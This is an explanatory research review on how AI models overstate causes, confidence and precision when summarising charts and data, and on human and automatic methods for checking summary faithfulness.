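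Giving the models more evidence didn't reliably reduce overreach. The smallest set of evidence covered activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as phone use, and the largest added context such as deadlines, locations or the academic calendar. From the smallest set to the largest, the average score under the less restrictive prompt fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in one dataset and from 0.165 to 0.102 in another, but stayed at about 0.17 in the third. That third dataset linked deadlines and classes to individual students, which Zhu and colleagues think gave the models material for plausible stories. GPT-5-nano's scores rose slightly in all three datasets. On a chart, a label marking the start of a vaccine rollout could have a similar effect, because it would suggest a cause as well as add a fact.

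The audit tested models that were small even by the standards of the time, and it gave them sensor records as text rather than chart images. Its rates therefore can't be applied to current vision-language models summarising charts. But because the models saw no images, misreading an image can't explain their unsupported causal claims, just as it couldn't in the summary of Adidas's profits.

### Prompts that restrict claims to the evidence

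The stricter prompt in the audit told the models to use only the listed evidence, avoid proposing causes they couldn't trace to it, acknowledge missing data, hedge where evidence was weak, and separate observations from interpretations. Average scores fell by 37 to 42%, to between 0.083 and 0.098.

Most of the benefit came from GPT-5-nano, whose scores fell by about 60% in every dataset. Qwen's fell by only 6 to 18%. Llama's fell by 23 to 46% overall, but rose in a few conditions where they had started very low. The prompt reduced unsupported causal claims more consistently than it reduced overconfident wording.

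Some explanations under the stricter prompt still went beyond the data. One student was barely active on a day with 13.86 hours of recorded sleep. Llama wrote that it couldn't determine the reason conclusively but suggested some anyway, and scored 0.312. For another inactive day, GPT-5-nano compared the readings with those from the previous days, named no cause and scored 0.

The comparison may understate the effect of restrictions, because the other prompt already asked models to flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted causal certainty. Both prompts also asked what might have contributed to the unusual day. A chart summary doesn't have to answer that question, so a developer could leave it out and tell the model to describe only trends.

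*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that a vaguer instruction, telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. That instruction may have failed because it doesn't mention scope or causes, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

### Summaries of science that broaden their source

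Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader:

- A statement about a particular group becomes a statement about a whole category.
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

In one abstract about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", changing the past tense to the present and an association to an effect. A similar change could turn "The rate fell after the rollout" into "Vaccination lowers death rates", which applies to every population and period, though the chart shows only one line over twenty weeks.

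The table gives the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion when the abstract had none.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts, so models don't always broaden conclusions. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. In a separate comparison based on 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for other doctors.

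Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as their standard and didn't check whether the broader conclusions were justified. Some may have been, since a present-tense statement about a well-established treatment can be accurate. But Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) report in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

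### Fluent causal text and causal chains

A fluent explanation can make it seem that the model has worked out how a cause produced its effect. Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, tested this by asking vision-language models to set out the steps from cause to effect. One question about a photograph of a beach was what a strong wind would do to the umbrellas, and a suitable chain was "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple or fly away".

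The benchmark has 49,500 questions about 5,500 everyday photographs, 500 of which the researchers kept for testing. Each model answered once in ordinary text and once with a chain followed by text. Two other models scored the answers out of 10. If T is the average score for ordinary text and C the average for chains, the Abstraction Gap is

(T − C) / T.

On questions about how a scene would have differed in other circumstances, CogVLM2 scored 8.11 for text and 1.37 for chains, a gap of (8.11 − 1.37)/8.11 ≈ 0.83. Seven of the eight older open models had average gaps of at least 0.50, while LLaVA-NeXT's was 0.03. Of two newer models, Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost none. Training five of the older models on 45,000 examples that included chains clearly helped two of them, though one of those still scored poorly on chains. The training made another model's chains worse.

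Part of the gap may come from difficulty with the format. CogVLM2 left out the requested chain and wrote only text in 81% of cases. When the researchers asked for the text first and the chain second, Qwen-VL-Chat's gap shrank from 0.50 to 0.14. They also tried comma-separated lists, but large gaps remained in the weaker models. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate poor reasoning from trouble with the format.

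The study isn't specific to charts, and its questions can be answered from common knowledge. A model could write a plausible causal chain for the invented chart, such as "vaccination → fewer infections → fewer deaths", without any evidence that this happened. The test shows whether a model can describe a mechanism, but a chart summary that names a cause needs evidence that the mechanism operated.

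### Forecasts

Claim (e), "Immunity will keep the rate low", combines an unsupported cause with a firm forecast. The forecast also depends on nothing else pushing the rate up.

Even with the cause removed, a forecast depends on how the line is extended. The invented rate halved every ten weeks, and continuing that pattern gives 1.5 at week 30. The rate also fell by 1.2 over the last five weeks, and extending that drop in a straight line gives 0.6 at week 30 and an impossible negative rate by week 35. The halving pattern is more sensible, but the chart can't show that it will continue.

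If a chart shows a rate halving every ten weeks but ends before week 30, the claim "The rate will be 1.5 at week 30" is overconfident, because the chart doesn't show whether the trend will continue. "The rate will probably be 1.5 at week 30" would also need evidence about how often such trends last. "If the rate keeps halving every ten weeks, it will reach 1.5 at week 30" is supported, because it states its assumption and the rest is a calculation from the chart.

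### False precision

A number can also be more precise than the chart supports. If the invented chart had no printed values and its axis ran from 0 to 12 over 400 pixels, each pixel would represent 0.03 deaths per 100,000. A summary that gave the last value as 3.02 would imply accuracy to within 0.005, a sixth of a pixel, when a reader could justify only "about 3."

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, tested this skill with 2,453 questions about charts without number labels. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 2% of the true value, because they had found that human estimates consistently fell within that margin. In the main test, people met that standard on only 78.6% of all questions and 65.2% of those about real line charts, so even people often can't read a line to within 2%. GPT-4o met it on 21.7% of all questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash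 on 55.3% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 66.3%, though newer models may do better.

Reading errors carry over into calculations. If the readings of 12.0 and 3.0 could each be off by 2%, the fall could be anywhere from 74% to 76%. "About 75%" would be a fair description, but "75.2%" would be more precise than the readings allow.

Models that extract a whole table from a chart have similar trouble. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), label errors made up at most 1.4% of any model's results, while wrong values made up 19 to 40%. Precise values were hardest to read on line and area charts. A summary can therefore get every label right and still state values more precisely than the model read them.

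### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Firm wording would be useful if models used it mainly when they were right. Researchers usually test this by asking a model to state its confidence as a number. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To measure the error, they sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

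where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. If a model gave 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 were correct, its ECE (expected calibration error) would be 0.30.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it tested were overconfident. On a set of difficult questions about images from many subjects, GPT-4.1 was correct 65.0% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.321. OpenAI's o3, which can use images in its reasoning, was correct 73.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.047. Most models were also worse calibrated when given the same information as an image instead of text.

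Models were also overconfident when answering questions about data tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), five models had average confidence of 88.9% to 99.5% but accuracy of 65.5% to 76.2%. GPT-4o was almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong, so its confidence was almost useless for spotting errors.

The evidence on charts is less direct. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models to find the false statement about each of 100 charts, then repeated the test with damaged images. When they covered the most informative parts of a chart, up to 7% of it, accuracy fell from 70% to 60% for GPT-4o, from 76% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 88% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often answered without mentioning that anything was hidden. They flagged poor quality more often on blurred charts,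 but in no more than 25 of 100 cases. Shin and colleagues call this overconfidence, though they didn't ask the models how sure they were.

Reasoning step by step doesn't necessarily improve a model's calibration. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that it usually worsened calibration when researchers measured confidence by the probabilities of the model's words, but improved it when they measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed. Stated confidence may also have little to do with the reasoning before it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers varied parts of the reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B, and its confidence in what it had seen barely changed in about 64 to 73% of cases. In a version trained for better calibration, the figure was 70 to 79%.

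Agreement between repeated answers is a better guide, but it can also mislead. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, drew each set of invented data in eight styles and asked three small open models the same question about every version. On 59 to 73% of questions, depending on the model, at least one answer differed from the others. Agreement was usually higher when the most common answer was correct, but a model could also make the same mistake every time. When they trained one model on its own most common answers, the accuracy of those answers on new types of chart fell by 10 to 27 percentage points across five runs, even though the model's answers agreed more often. Similarly, a model could credit vaccination in all twenty summaries of a chart that contains no evidence for that claim.

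None of these studies tested whether causal claims in chart summaries are more often true when they are worded firmly than when they are hedged. Such a test would require independently establishing the cause of each trend.

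## Human ratings of faithfulness

Researchers usually ask people to judge whether a chart supports a causal claim in its summary. This is much easier than finding out what caused the trend, because raters need only the summary, the chart and its data. But the error rate they report for a model depends heavily on how the researchers set up the task. Published rates for GPT-4V, a model from 2023, range from 5% to 83%.

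### Designing a rating study

Researchers must first choose whether raters will judge whole summaries, sentences or single claims. Suppose a model puts the five claims about the invented chart into three sentences: "The rate fell from 12.0 to 3.0, a drop of 75%. It fell faster in the first ten weeks. Vaccination caused the fall, and immunity will keep the rate low." Another version arranges the same claims differently: "Vaccination caused the rate to fall from 12.0 to 3.0, a drop of 75%. It fell faster in the first ten weeks. Immunity will keep the rate low."

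| Unit | Unsupported content, first version | Unsupported content, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Sentence | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Claim | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The share of faulty sentences doubles although the claims are the same. Counting claims avoids this, but someone must first split the sentences into claims, and people may split them differently. If one person treats "from 12.0 to 3.0, a drop of 75%" as a single claim, the result becomes 2 of 4.

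An overall score for the summary hides even more. A rater who scores accuracy from 1 to 5 might give the invented summary a 4 because the numbers and the trend are right and only the last sentence seems doubtful. A summary that misread the final rate as 4.0 but named no cause might also get a 4. A developer who saw only these scores couldn't tell that one summary had a wrong number and the other had two unsupported claims, (d) and (e). Averaging accuracy with other qualities makes this worse, since a 3 for accuracy and a 5 for fluency also average 4.

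The safest choice is to give raters both the chart image and its data table. Raters who see only the image can judge the trend but may not be able to tell 3.0 from 3.1 on an axis, while those who see only the table can check the numbers but would miss a note printed on the chart, such as the date when vaccination began. Raters shouldn't also get the article that the chart came from unless the model had it too, because they might count a causal claim as supported when only the article supports it.

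For causal claims, the choice of rating categories probably matters most. If raters can mark a claim only as correct or incorrect, some will mark "Vaccination caused the fall" correct because it is plausible, and others will mark it incorrect because the chart doesn't show it. A separate "unsupported" category fits such claims better than either label. Researchers who also want to measure overconfidence need another question about the wording, because "may have contributed" and "caused" would both be marked unsupported.

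### Error types in CHOCOLATE

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared captioning systems using a set of human ratings called CHOCOLATE. For each of six systems, they sampled 100 charts from VisText and 100 from Pew, which gave 1,187 usable captions with 5,323 sentences. Seven crowdworkers rated the captions. Each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more, and had passed tests that used captions the researchers had rated themselves. The workers compared each caption with the chart image, without the data table, and marked every type of error they found.

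The table applies the seven error types to the invented chart.

| Error type | Invented example | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "The rate at week 10 was 8.0." | Contradicted |
| Label | "The chart shows monthly deaths." | Contradicted |
| Trend | "The rate rose." | Contradicted |
| Magnitude | "The rate fell only slightly." | Contradicted |
| Out-of-context | "Vaccination caused the fall." | Unsupported |
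| Nonsense | "From week 0 the rate of the of." | None |
| Grammatical | "The rate are fall." | None |

An out-of-context error introduces something that isn't in the chart. The researchers give the example "Vietnamese have the highest turnout rates among Asians", written about a chart that shows Asians as one group. The claim could be true, but readers can't confirm it from the chart.

This category is close to "unsupported", but it doesn't separate causal claims from other additions. An irrelevant fact about a company would count the same as an invented explanation. The category could also miss some causal claims, because the workers' instructions defined it as introducing concepts that are not present in the chart. If a chart plotted both vaccine doses and deaths, "Vaccination caused the fall" would introduce no new concept, so a worker who followed the instructions literally might mark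 no error, even though the chart wouldn't support the claim.

Huang and colleagues show the frequency of out-of-context errors only in a bar chart without printed values, but they report that the specialised models made noticeably more of these errors on Pew charts than on VisText charts. Their exact figures combine all factual errors, including both unsupported and contradicted claims. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. A caption counts as wrong if any of its sentences has a factual error, and grammatical mistakes don't count.

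| Type of system | Sentences per caption | Sentences with an error | Captions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised chart models (ChartT5, MatCha, UniChart) | 2.3 | 74.0% | 81.2% |
| Table extraction by DePlot, then text by GPT-4 | 5.0 | 47.5% | 86.2% |
| General vision-language models (GPT-4V, Bard) | 7.5 | 43.0% | 81.3% |

The specialised and general models look equally bad when measured by the share of captions with errors, but the general models did much better when measured by the share of sentences with errors. The general models wrote about three times as many sentences per caption, which gave them more chances to make at least one mistake. GPT-4V had errors in 18% of its sentences about Pew charts but in 50% of the captions. On VisText, the figures were 37% and 83%. All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

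The researchers also noticed that an error can be rare because models seldom make the kind of claim it affects, rather than because they are skilled. Magnitude errors were uncommon per sentence, mainly because few captions described how large a change was. In a sample of 30 VisText captions by ChartT5, only three sentences did so, and all three were wrong. Similarly, a model that seldom mentioned causes could have a low rate of unsupported causes per sentence even if every cause it mentioned was unsupported.

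### Ratings that overlook added causes

Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension*, themselves rated summaries by three commercial models. In 100 samples, they found factual errors in 5% for GPT-4V, 16% for Claude 3 Haiku and 27% for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The 5% for GPT-4V is far below the 50% and 83% in CHOCOLATE. The charts and model versions differed somewhat, but both studies used charts from Pew and Statista, so most of the gap probably comes from what the raters counted as errors. Islam and colleagues don't define an error for this comparison, and another of their results suggests they left many errors out. GPT-4V referred to visual features such as colour in 189 of 200 summaries, and 80 of those references were wrong. In one case it described several shades of blue on a chart whose bars were all the same colour.

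They also sorted the sentences from 200 summaries by semantic level and counted the errors at each level. The table adds up their counts.

| Model | Sentences | With errors | Level 4 sentences | Level 4 with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 512 | 70 (13.7%) | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4V | 589 | 39 (6.6%) | 0 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 528 | 27 (5.1%) | 3 | 1 |

Only nine of the 1,629 sentences (0.6%) were at Level 4, which is a rough measure of how often these older models added outside context without being asked. Their task was narrow: to write one paragraph about trends and important data points, focusing on axes and colours. Newer models added far more outside context when Eliza and Rahman invited it in their prompt.

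Islam and colleagues counted no errors in Gemini's six Level 4 sentences, although content at that level goes beyond the chart by definition. For these sentences, at least, they were rating factuality rather than faithfulness to the chart. Elsewhere they treat accurate additions as a strength. For a chart of American unemployment that began in May 2020, Gemini gave the peak as 23.1 million in April, which the researchers found was close to official statistics. The same answer said the later decline was "likely due to the improving economy and the lifting of COVID-19 restrictions". The statistics used to check the peak only count unemployed people, so they can't confirm this cause.

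When the researchers rated answers to open-ended questions, they checked only whether an answer contradicted the reference answer. By that standard, 4% of Claude's answers had errors, 5% of GPT-4V's and 17% of Gemini's. If a reference answer for the invented chart reported only the fall to 3.0, an answer that attributed the fall to vaccination would pass.

The same researchers did notice added causes when they read 200 GPT-4V responses to look for bias. Asked only what type of trend a chart showed, GPT-4V described Estonia's growth in output per worker and added that a slight dip around 2008–2009 "could correspond to the global financial crisis". The researchers doubted this because output grew in Lebanon and Costa Rica at the time. Like the comparison between Adidas and Puma, this one can't settle whether the crisis caused the dip, but the chart doesn't support the link. The researchers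 mention several such cases without giving a count.

Rating single sentences doesn't help detect unsupported causal claims if the list of errors has no category for them. In *ChartInsighter*, Wang, Wang and colleagues built a system that summarises line charts from their data tables and the code that describes their design. To develop a list of errors, they read 80 summaries by GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. They found 199 problems in 1,083 sentences and sorted them into ten types, such as wrong values, wrong trend directions and ordinary points described as peaks. One type covers badly scaled descriptions, such as calling a minor fluctuation "significant". ChatGPT made the opposite mistake when it called a 65% fall in Adidas's profits a "slight dip".

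Six people with a background in visualisation then labelled summaries of 75 charts sentence by sentence. The researchers checked the labels but report no figure for agreement. Six people also scored each summary from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and match with the chart. The researchers averaged these scores into one rating. VL2NL in the table is an earlier system that mainly describes a chart's construction and statistics.

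| System | Hallucinations per sentence | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| VL2NL | 1.63 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.48 | 2.86 |
| ChartInsighter | 0.14 | 3.79 |

The two measures put the systems in the same order, but neither provides much information about invented causes. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked only for content at Levels 1 to 3, so their list has no type for outside explanations. It does include omitted details, which tied with wrong trend directions as the most common problem, at 22.1% each. A summary of the invented chart that omitted an important detail would therefore count as a hallucination. Claims (d) and (e) might not, unless a rater put them under "junk description", a type meant for vague or meaningless statements. ChartInsighter's low rate is good evidence that it describes data more accurately than GPT-4 did, but a system could match that rate while inventing causes.

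### What agreement between raters means

Researchers often have several people rate the same sentences to check whether the results depend on the rater. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of sentences that raters label the same way, but this can be high even when they disagree about most of the unsupported sentences. In this invented example, two raters label 100 sentences.

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: unsupported | Total |
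|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: supported | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: unsupported | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 sentences. Since each of them marks 90% as supported, though, they would agree on many sentences even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each chose "supported" at random 90% of the time would both choose it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both choose "unsupported" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That makes pₑ = 0.82, so

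κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. These raters' kappa is below 0.5. Of the 15 sentences that at least one rater marked as unsupported, both marked only five. A study would therefore report a rate of 5% if it required both raters to flag a sentence, and 15% if it required only one.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose both raters had marked 45 sentences as supported and 45 as unsupported, and disagreed on the other ten, with each rater marking five of those as supported. They would still agree on 90% of the sentences, but chance agreement would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

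Huang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.63 for CHOCOLATE. About half of the sentences had errors, so an imbalance between labels can't have lowered kappa much. But this kappa measures agreement on whether a sentence had any factual error, so two workers could agree that a sentence was wrong and still disagree about whether it made a claim that went beyond the chart.

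Gwet's AC1, which Lim and colleagues used in their 2025 study, estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. For the table above, chance agreement would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and AC1 would be 0.88, twice the kappa, so results on the two scales aren't comparable. Lim and colleagues' raters agreed much less about hallucinations than about accuracy, which suggests that people find it harder to agree on what a chart leaves out than on what it shows.

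High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Two raters might both mark claim (d) as supported because they believe that vaccines prevent deaths, even though the chart doesn't support the claim.

### Why raters miss plausible causes

Readers can catch some invented causes without seeing the chart. Islam and colleagues quote a summary that describes a "clear upward trend" in deaths from influenza and pneumonia and calls it "likely due to improvements in public health measures, such as vaccination and sanitation". Better public health wouldn't normally raise deaths. If the summary had described a downward trend, the same explanation would have sounded sensible, but the chart still wouldn't have supported it.

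Raters who check the numbers in a sentence first may also become less careful once those turn out to be right. But the main difficulty is probably that people use what they already believe to judge what a chart shows. Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) tested how readily people see causes in simple data in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*. Their first experiment was in effect a label-swap test on people. They generated 100 data points with a moderate correlation of 0.6 and gave the same data four sets of labels: smoking and lung cancer, eating breakfast and school grades, spending on sporting events and fitness, and use of the Internet Explorer browser and homicide.

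Each of the 136 participants saw all four relationships, each in a different format. They wrote down their conclusions, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a correlational statement and a causal one. The causal statement about breakfast was that students would get higher grades if they ate it more often.

| Format | Average agreement with the causal statement | Participants who wrote a causal conclusion |
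|---|---|---|
| Bar chart with two bars | 76.6 | 33.8% |
| Text | 71.3 | 39.0% |
| Line chart | 68.4 | 18.4% |
| Scatter plot | 67.3 | 20.6% |

On average, participants wrote a causal conclusion in 28% of cases before anyone had suggested one. They agreed with causal statements they read much more often than they wrote their own, and reading a statement is closer to what a rater does with a summary.

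The labels affected causal ratings far more than the format did. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation a factor explains, was 0.274 for the plausibility of the causal link and 0.026 for the format. People with more education gave slightly lower causal ratings, an even smaller effect.

Agreeing with a causal statement isn't always a mistake, since some are true, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Xiong and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with the statements, not whether the data supported them. But a rater asked whether the data support a claim can easily judge whether the claim is true instead. The rater would then accept a familiar causal claim but might reject a less familiar one with the same evidence.

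Beliefs can also lead people to reject what a chart shows. Some participants took the data on Internet Explorer or sporting events as a causal claim, found the claim absurd and denied any correlation. A few seemed to apply the rule that correlation is not causation without understanding it. Raters might similarly mark a surprising but supported trend as an error.

The other two experiments replaced the familiar labels with names such as X and Y. In one, 129 people saw data sorted into 2, 8 or 16 groups. Average causal ratings fell as the chart showed more detail, from 84.8 for 2 groups to 83.0 for 8 and 63.7 for 16. In the last experiment, which showed every data point separately, the averages were 55.5 for dots, 52.0 for lines and 43.2 for bars. Ratings of correlation changed similarly, so simpler charts may have seemed more causal because the relationship looked stronger.

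The charts in these experiments all showed two variables, but the invented chart shows one variable over time, and the cause appears only in the summary. The experiments are therefore indirect evidence about raters. Still, a smooth line through five points has little scatter that would make anyone doubt a simple explanation.

Raters need to see the chart, but seeing it could make a causal claim more convincing. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020) reports that a scatter plot shown with an answer can create an illusion of causality. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) reports that people reading bar charts and line graphs also tend to treat the variable used to group the data as a cause.

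Researchers can make this mistake less likely by asking raters "Does the chart show this?" and "Do you think it is true?" as separate questions, and by having them point to the evidence. Raters can point to the first and last values on the line for claim (a), but the chart contains no evidence for claim (d).

Researchers can estimate how many unsupported causes raters still miss by planting some in the summaries. Suppose they add 20 plausible but unsupported causes and the raters catch 12, or 60%. If the same raters flag 9 unsupported causes among the models' own claims, the true number is probably nearer 9 ÷ 0.60 = 15. This assumes that the raters raise no false alarms and that the planted causes are as hard to spot as the models' own. Planting causes would also be a useful check on the ratings that researchers use to test automatic checkers such as ChartVE, the entailment model from the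 CHOCOLATE study.

### What blind readers can and cannot rate

Blind readers can say whether a description is useful, clear or too long, as they did for Lundgard and Satyanarayan, but they can't judge its faithfulness from the text alone. "The rate fell to 3.0" and "The rate fell to 6.0" are equally clear, and only someone with access to the chart or its data can tell which is right.

In *Automated German Alt Text Generation for News Charts*, Vannini, Locher and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write alt text for charts in the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, working from the charts and their underlying data. Five people with visual impairments rated the alt text for 12 charts, for a total of 60 sets of ratings. They scored neutrality, clarity, conciseness and "perceived completeness", meaning whether the text seemed to cover everything important. The researchers used a model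 to judge correctness and actual completeness, because rating these requires access to the chart and its data.

The participants gave high scores overall. They marked texts down for unexplained technical terms, long lists of numbers and wording suited to readers who could look back at the chart. These ratings cover a newer model than CHOCOLATE does, but they don't show how often the model adds causes, because the prompt prohibited causal interpretation and the participants couldn't check whether the texts followed that instruction.

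An invented cause could even make a text seem more complete. Perceived completeness depended mainly on whether a text gave a coherent overall picture, and an explanation can make a description feel more coherent. A reader told that the death rate fell from 12.0 to 3.0 because of vaccination might reasonably feel that less was missing than if told only about the fall.

Blind people could check much of a summary themselves if they had the data in a table that a screen reader can read. Vannini and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with visual impairments called such tables a high priority. In the invented example, a blind reader could find the 3.0 at week 20 and calculate the 75% drop. The column headings, "Week" and "Deaths per 100,000", would also show that the data contain nothing about vaccination.

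## Comparing a summary with the underlying data

A program can automatically look up each of a summary's claims in the data, as a blind reader could do by hand with an accessible table. This finds wrong numbers and trends. It can also flag a cause that appears nowhere in the data, but it can't show whether that cause is true.

### The procedure

1. Get the table. The table used to draw the chart is best. If it isn't available, a model can extract one from the image. The title, axis labels and any printed notes should stay with the table, because they are also evidence.
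2. Split the summary into claims that could each be right or wrong on their own.
3. Match each claim to cells in the table, or to a calculation on those cells.
4. Return "supported" if the cells or the calculation agree with the claim, "contradicted" if they conflict with it, and "not found" if the table has nothing that could settle it.

"Not found" is the checker's result for an unsupported claim. The table below applies the procedure to the invented summary.

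| Claim | What the checker looks up or calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The rate fell from 12.0 to 3.0. | Week 0 is 12.0 and week 20 is 3.0. | Supported |
| (b) That is a drop of 75%. | (12.0 − 3.0) ÷ 12.0 = 0.75 | Supported |
| (c) It fell faster in the first ten weeks. | 12.0 − 6.0 = 6.0, and 6.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 | Supported |
| (d) Vaccination caused the fall. | No column for vaccination, and no comparison without it | Not found |
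| (e) Immunity will keep the rate low. | No column for immunity, and no row after week 20 | Not found |

The result for (c) assumes that speed is measured in absolute terms. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) handles ambiguous wording by having a model test several reasonable interpretations and record each result. One model plans the check, another carries it out and a third reviews it.

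Some checkers match claims to data by writing code. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) uses prompts that tell a model to write database queries or Python. The code would divide 9.0 by 12.0 for claim (b), but would have no column to use for claim (d). The model may label a claim "not verifiable" only after it has examined the data and found that the table lacks relevant information. Examining the data matters because a poor search can miss information that is there. For example, a checker that only matched words might not connect a claim about deaths to a column headed "Mortality".

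Comparing a summary with the data table seems to work better than having a vision-language model compare it with the chart image. *Format Matters* (2025) tested 12 models on scientific claims and found that they did better with tables as evidence than with charts. *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026) looked inside three open models to explain the gap. Information from the chart was present in the models' intermediate calculations, but it didn't reach the point where they chose an answer.

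### Giving the cause its own verdict

Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters most when it combines a cause with a correct number. Saha and colleagues discuss a claim that a company's franchising revenue rose by 40.6% "due to more stores in operation", despite inflation and intense competition. The evidence confirmed the 40.6% but contained nothing about competition from various sectors, so one reviewing model rejected the whole claim. Others accepted it because they treated the revenue figure as essential and the competition as background. Saha and colleagues consider accepting the claim correct, but they don't discuss whether the evidence supported attributing the increase to more stores.

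They instruct the checking model to judge a claim by its main point. "The rate fell from 12.0 to 3.0 because of vaccination" could therefore pass if the model treats the fall as the main point and vaccination as a detail. This may suit a financial auditor who mostly cares about the revenue figure, but a checker meant to catch unsupported causal claims has to judge "because of vaccination" separately.

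### Why "not found" is the right result for a cause

A checker needs a "not found" answer as well as "true" and "false", for the same reason that raters need an "unsupported" category. Suppose a table shows a fall in deaths, and one claim says that vaccination contributed to it while another says that it didn't. The correct answer for both is "not found", because the table has no information about the cause. A checker limited to "true" and "false" will mark both claims false if it treats everything missing from the table as false, even though one of them must be true. If it uses general knowledge instead, it is no longer checking the claims against the chart.

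Without the third answer, a program that rewrites false sentences might turn "Vaccination caused the fall" into "Vaccination did not cause the fall", which is just as unsupported. Two answers, "supported" and "not supported", are enough if the program only deletes sentences, because it would delete contradicted and unsupported claims alike.

Several recent systems return three answers, including the step-by-step checker in *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025). But a test with three labels doesn't necessarily include causal claims. In *ClimateViz*, Su, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 49,862 claims about 2,896 climate charts and labelled each one "support", "refute" or "not enough information". They made claims for the last group by making specific details vaguer, such as changing "Florida" to "a coastal region", or by swapping one quantity for another, such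 as an average for a maximum. Some of the vaguer claims may still be supported, since Florida is a coastal region. The best models chose the right label for 76.2% to 77.8% of claims, compared with 89.3% and 92.7% for people. Models therefore still make many mistakes when checking charts, but these scores don't measure how well they recognise a plausible cause that the chart doesn't show.

### ChaTS-Critic and its agreement with people

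Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi*, automated most of this procedure. Their checker, ChaTS-Critic, first uses a model called DePlot to extract a table from the chart image. It then gives the table, the title and one sentence of the summary to a language model, PaLM-2, which reasons about the sentence and answers true or false. It repeats this eight times and averages the answers to get a score, f(s), between 0 and 1. A sentence passes if its score is above 0.75, and the score for a whole summary is

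F(S) = (number of sentences that pass) / (number of sentences).

To test the checker, the researchers sampled 60 Statista charts. Ten colleagues judged whether each chart entailed each sentence of the original text and of several sets of generated summaries. One person rated each example, after a trial in which pairs of raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. In the table, "rejected" sentences are those the raters said the chart did not entail, whether contradicted or unsupported. The share caught is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

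| Text | Sentences rejected by raters | Share of those caught by ChaTS-Critic | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Statista text | 40.0% | 67% | 0.62 |
| PaLM-2 summaries | 24.5% | 52% | 0.45 |
| Summaries chosen using original tables | 16.7% | 44% | 0.44 |
| Summaries chosen using extracted tables | 10.6% | 34% | 0.51 |

ChaTS-Critic agreed moderately well with human judgments, and better than scores that compare a summary with a reference text did. But it missed about half of the faulty sentences in ordinary PaLM-2 summaries and wrongly rejected 9% of the good ones. It caught a smaller share of the faulty sentences in the last two rows, probably because the researchers had already used it to choose those summaries, leaving the kind of faults it tends to miss.

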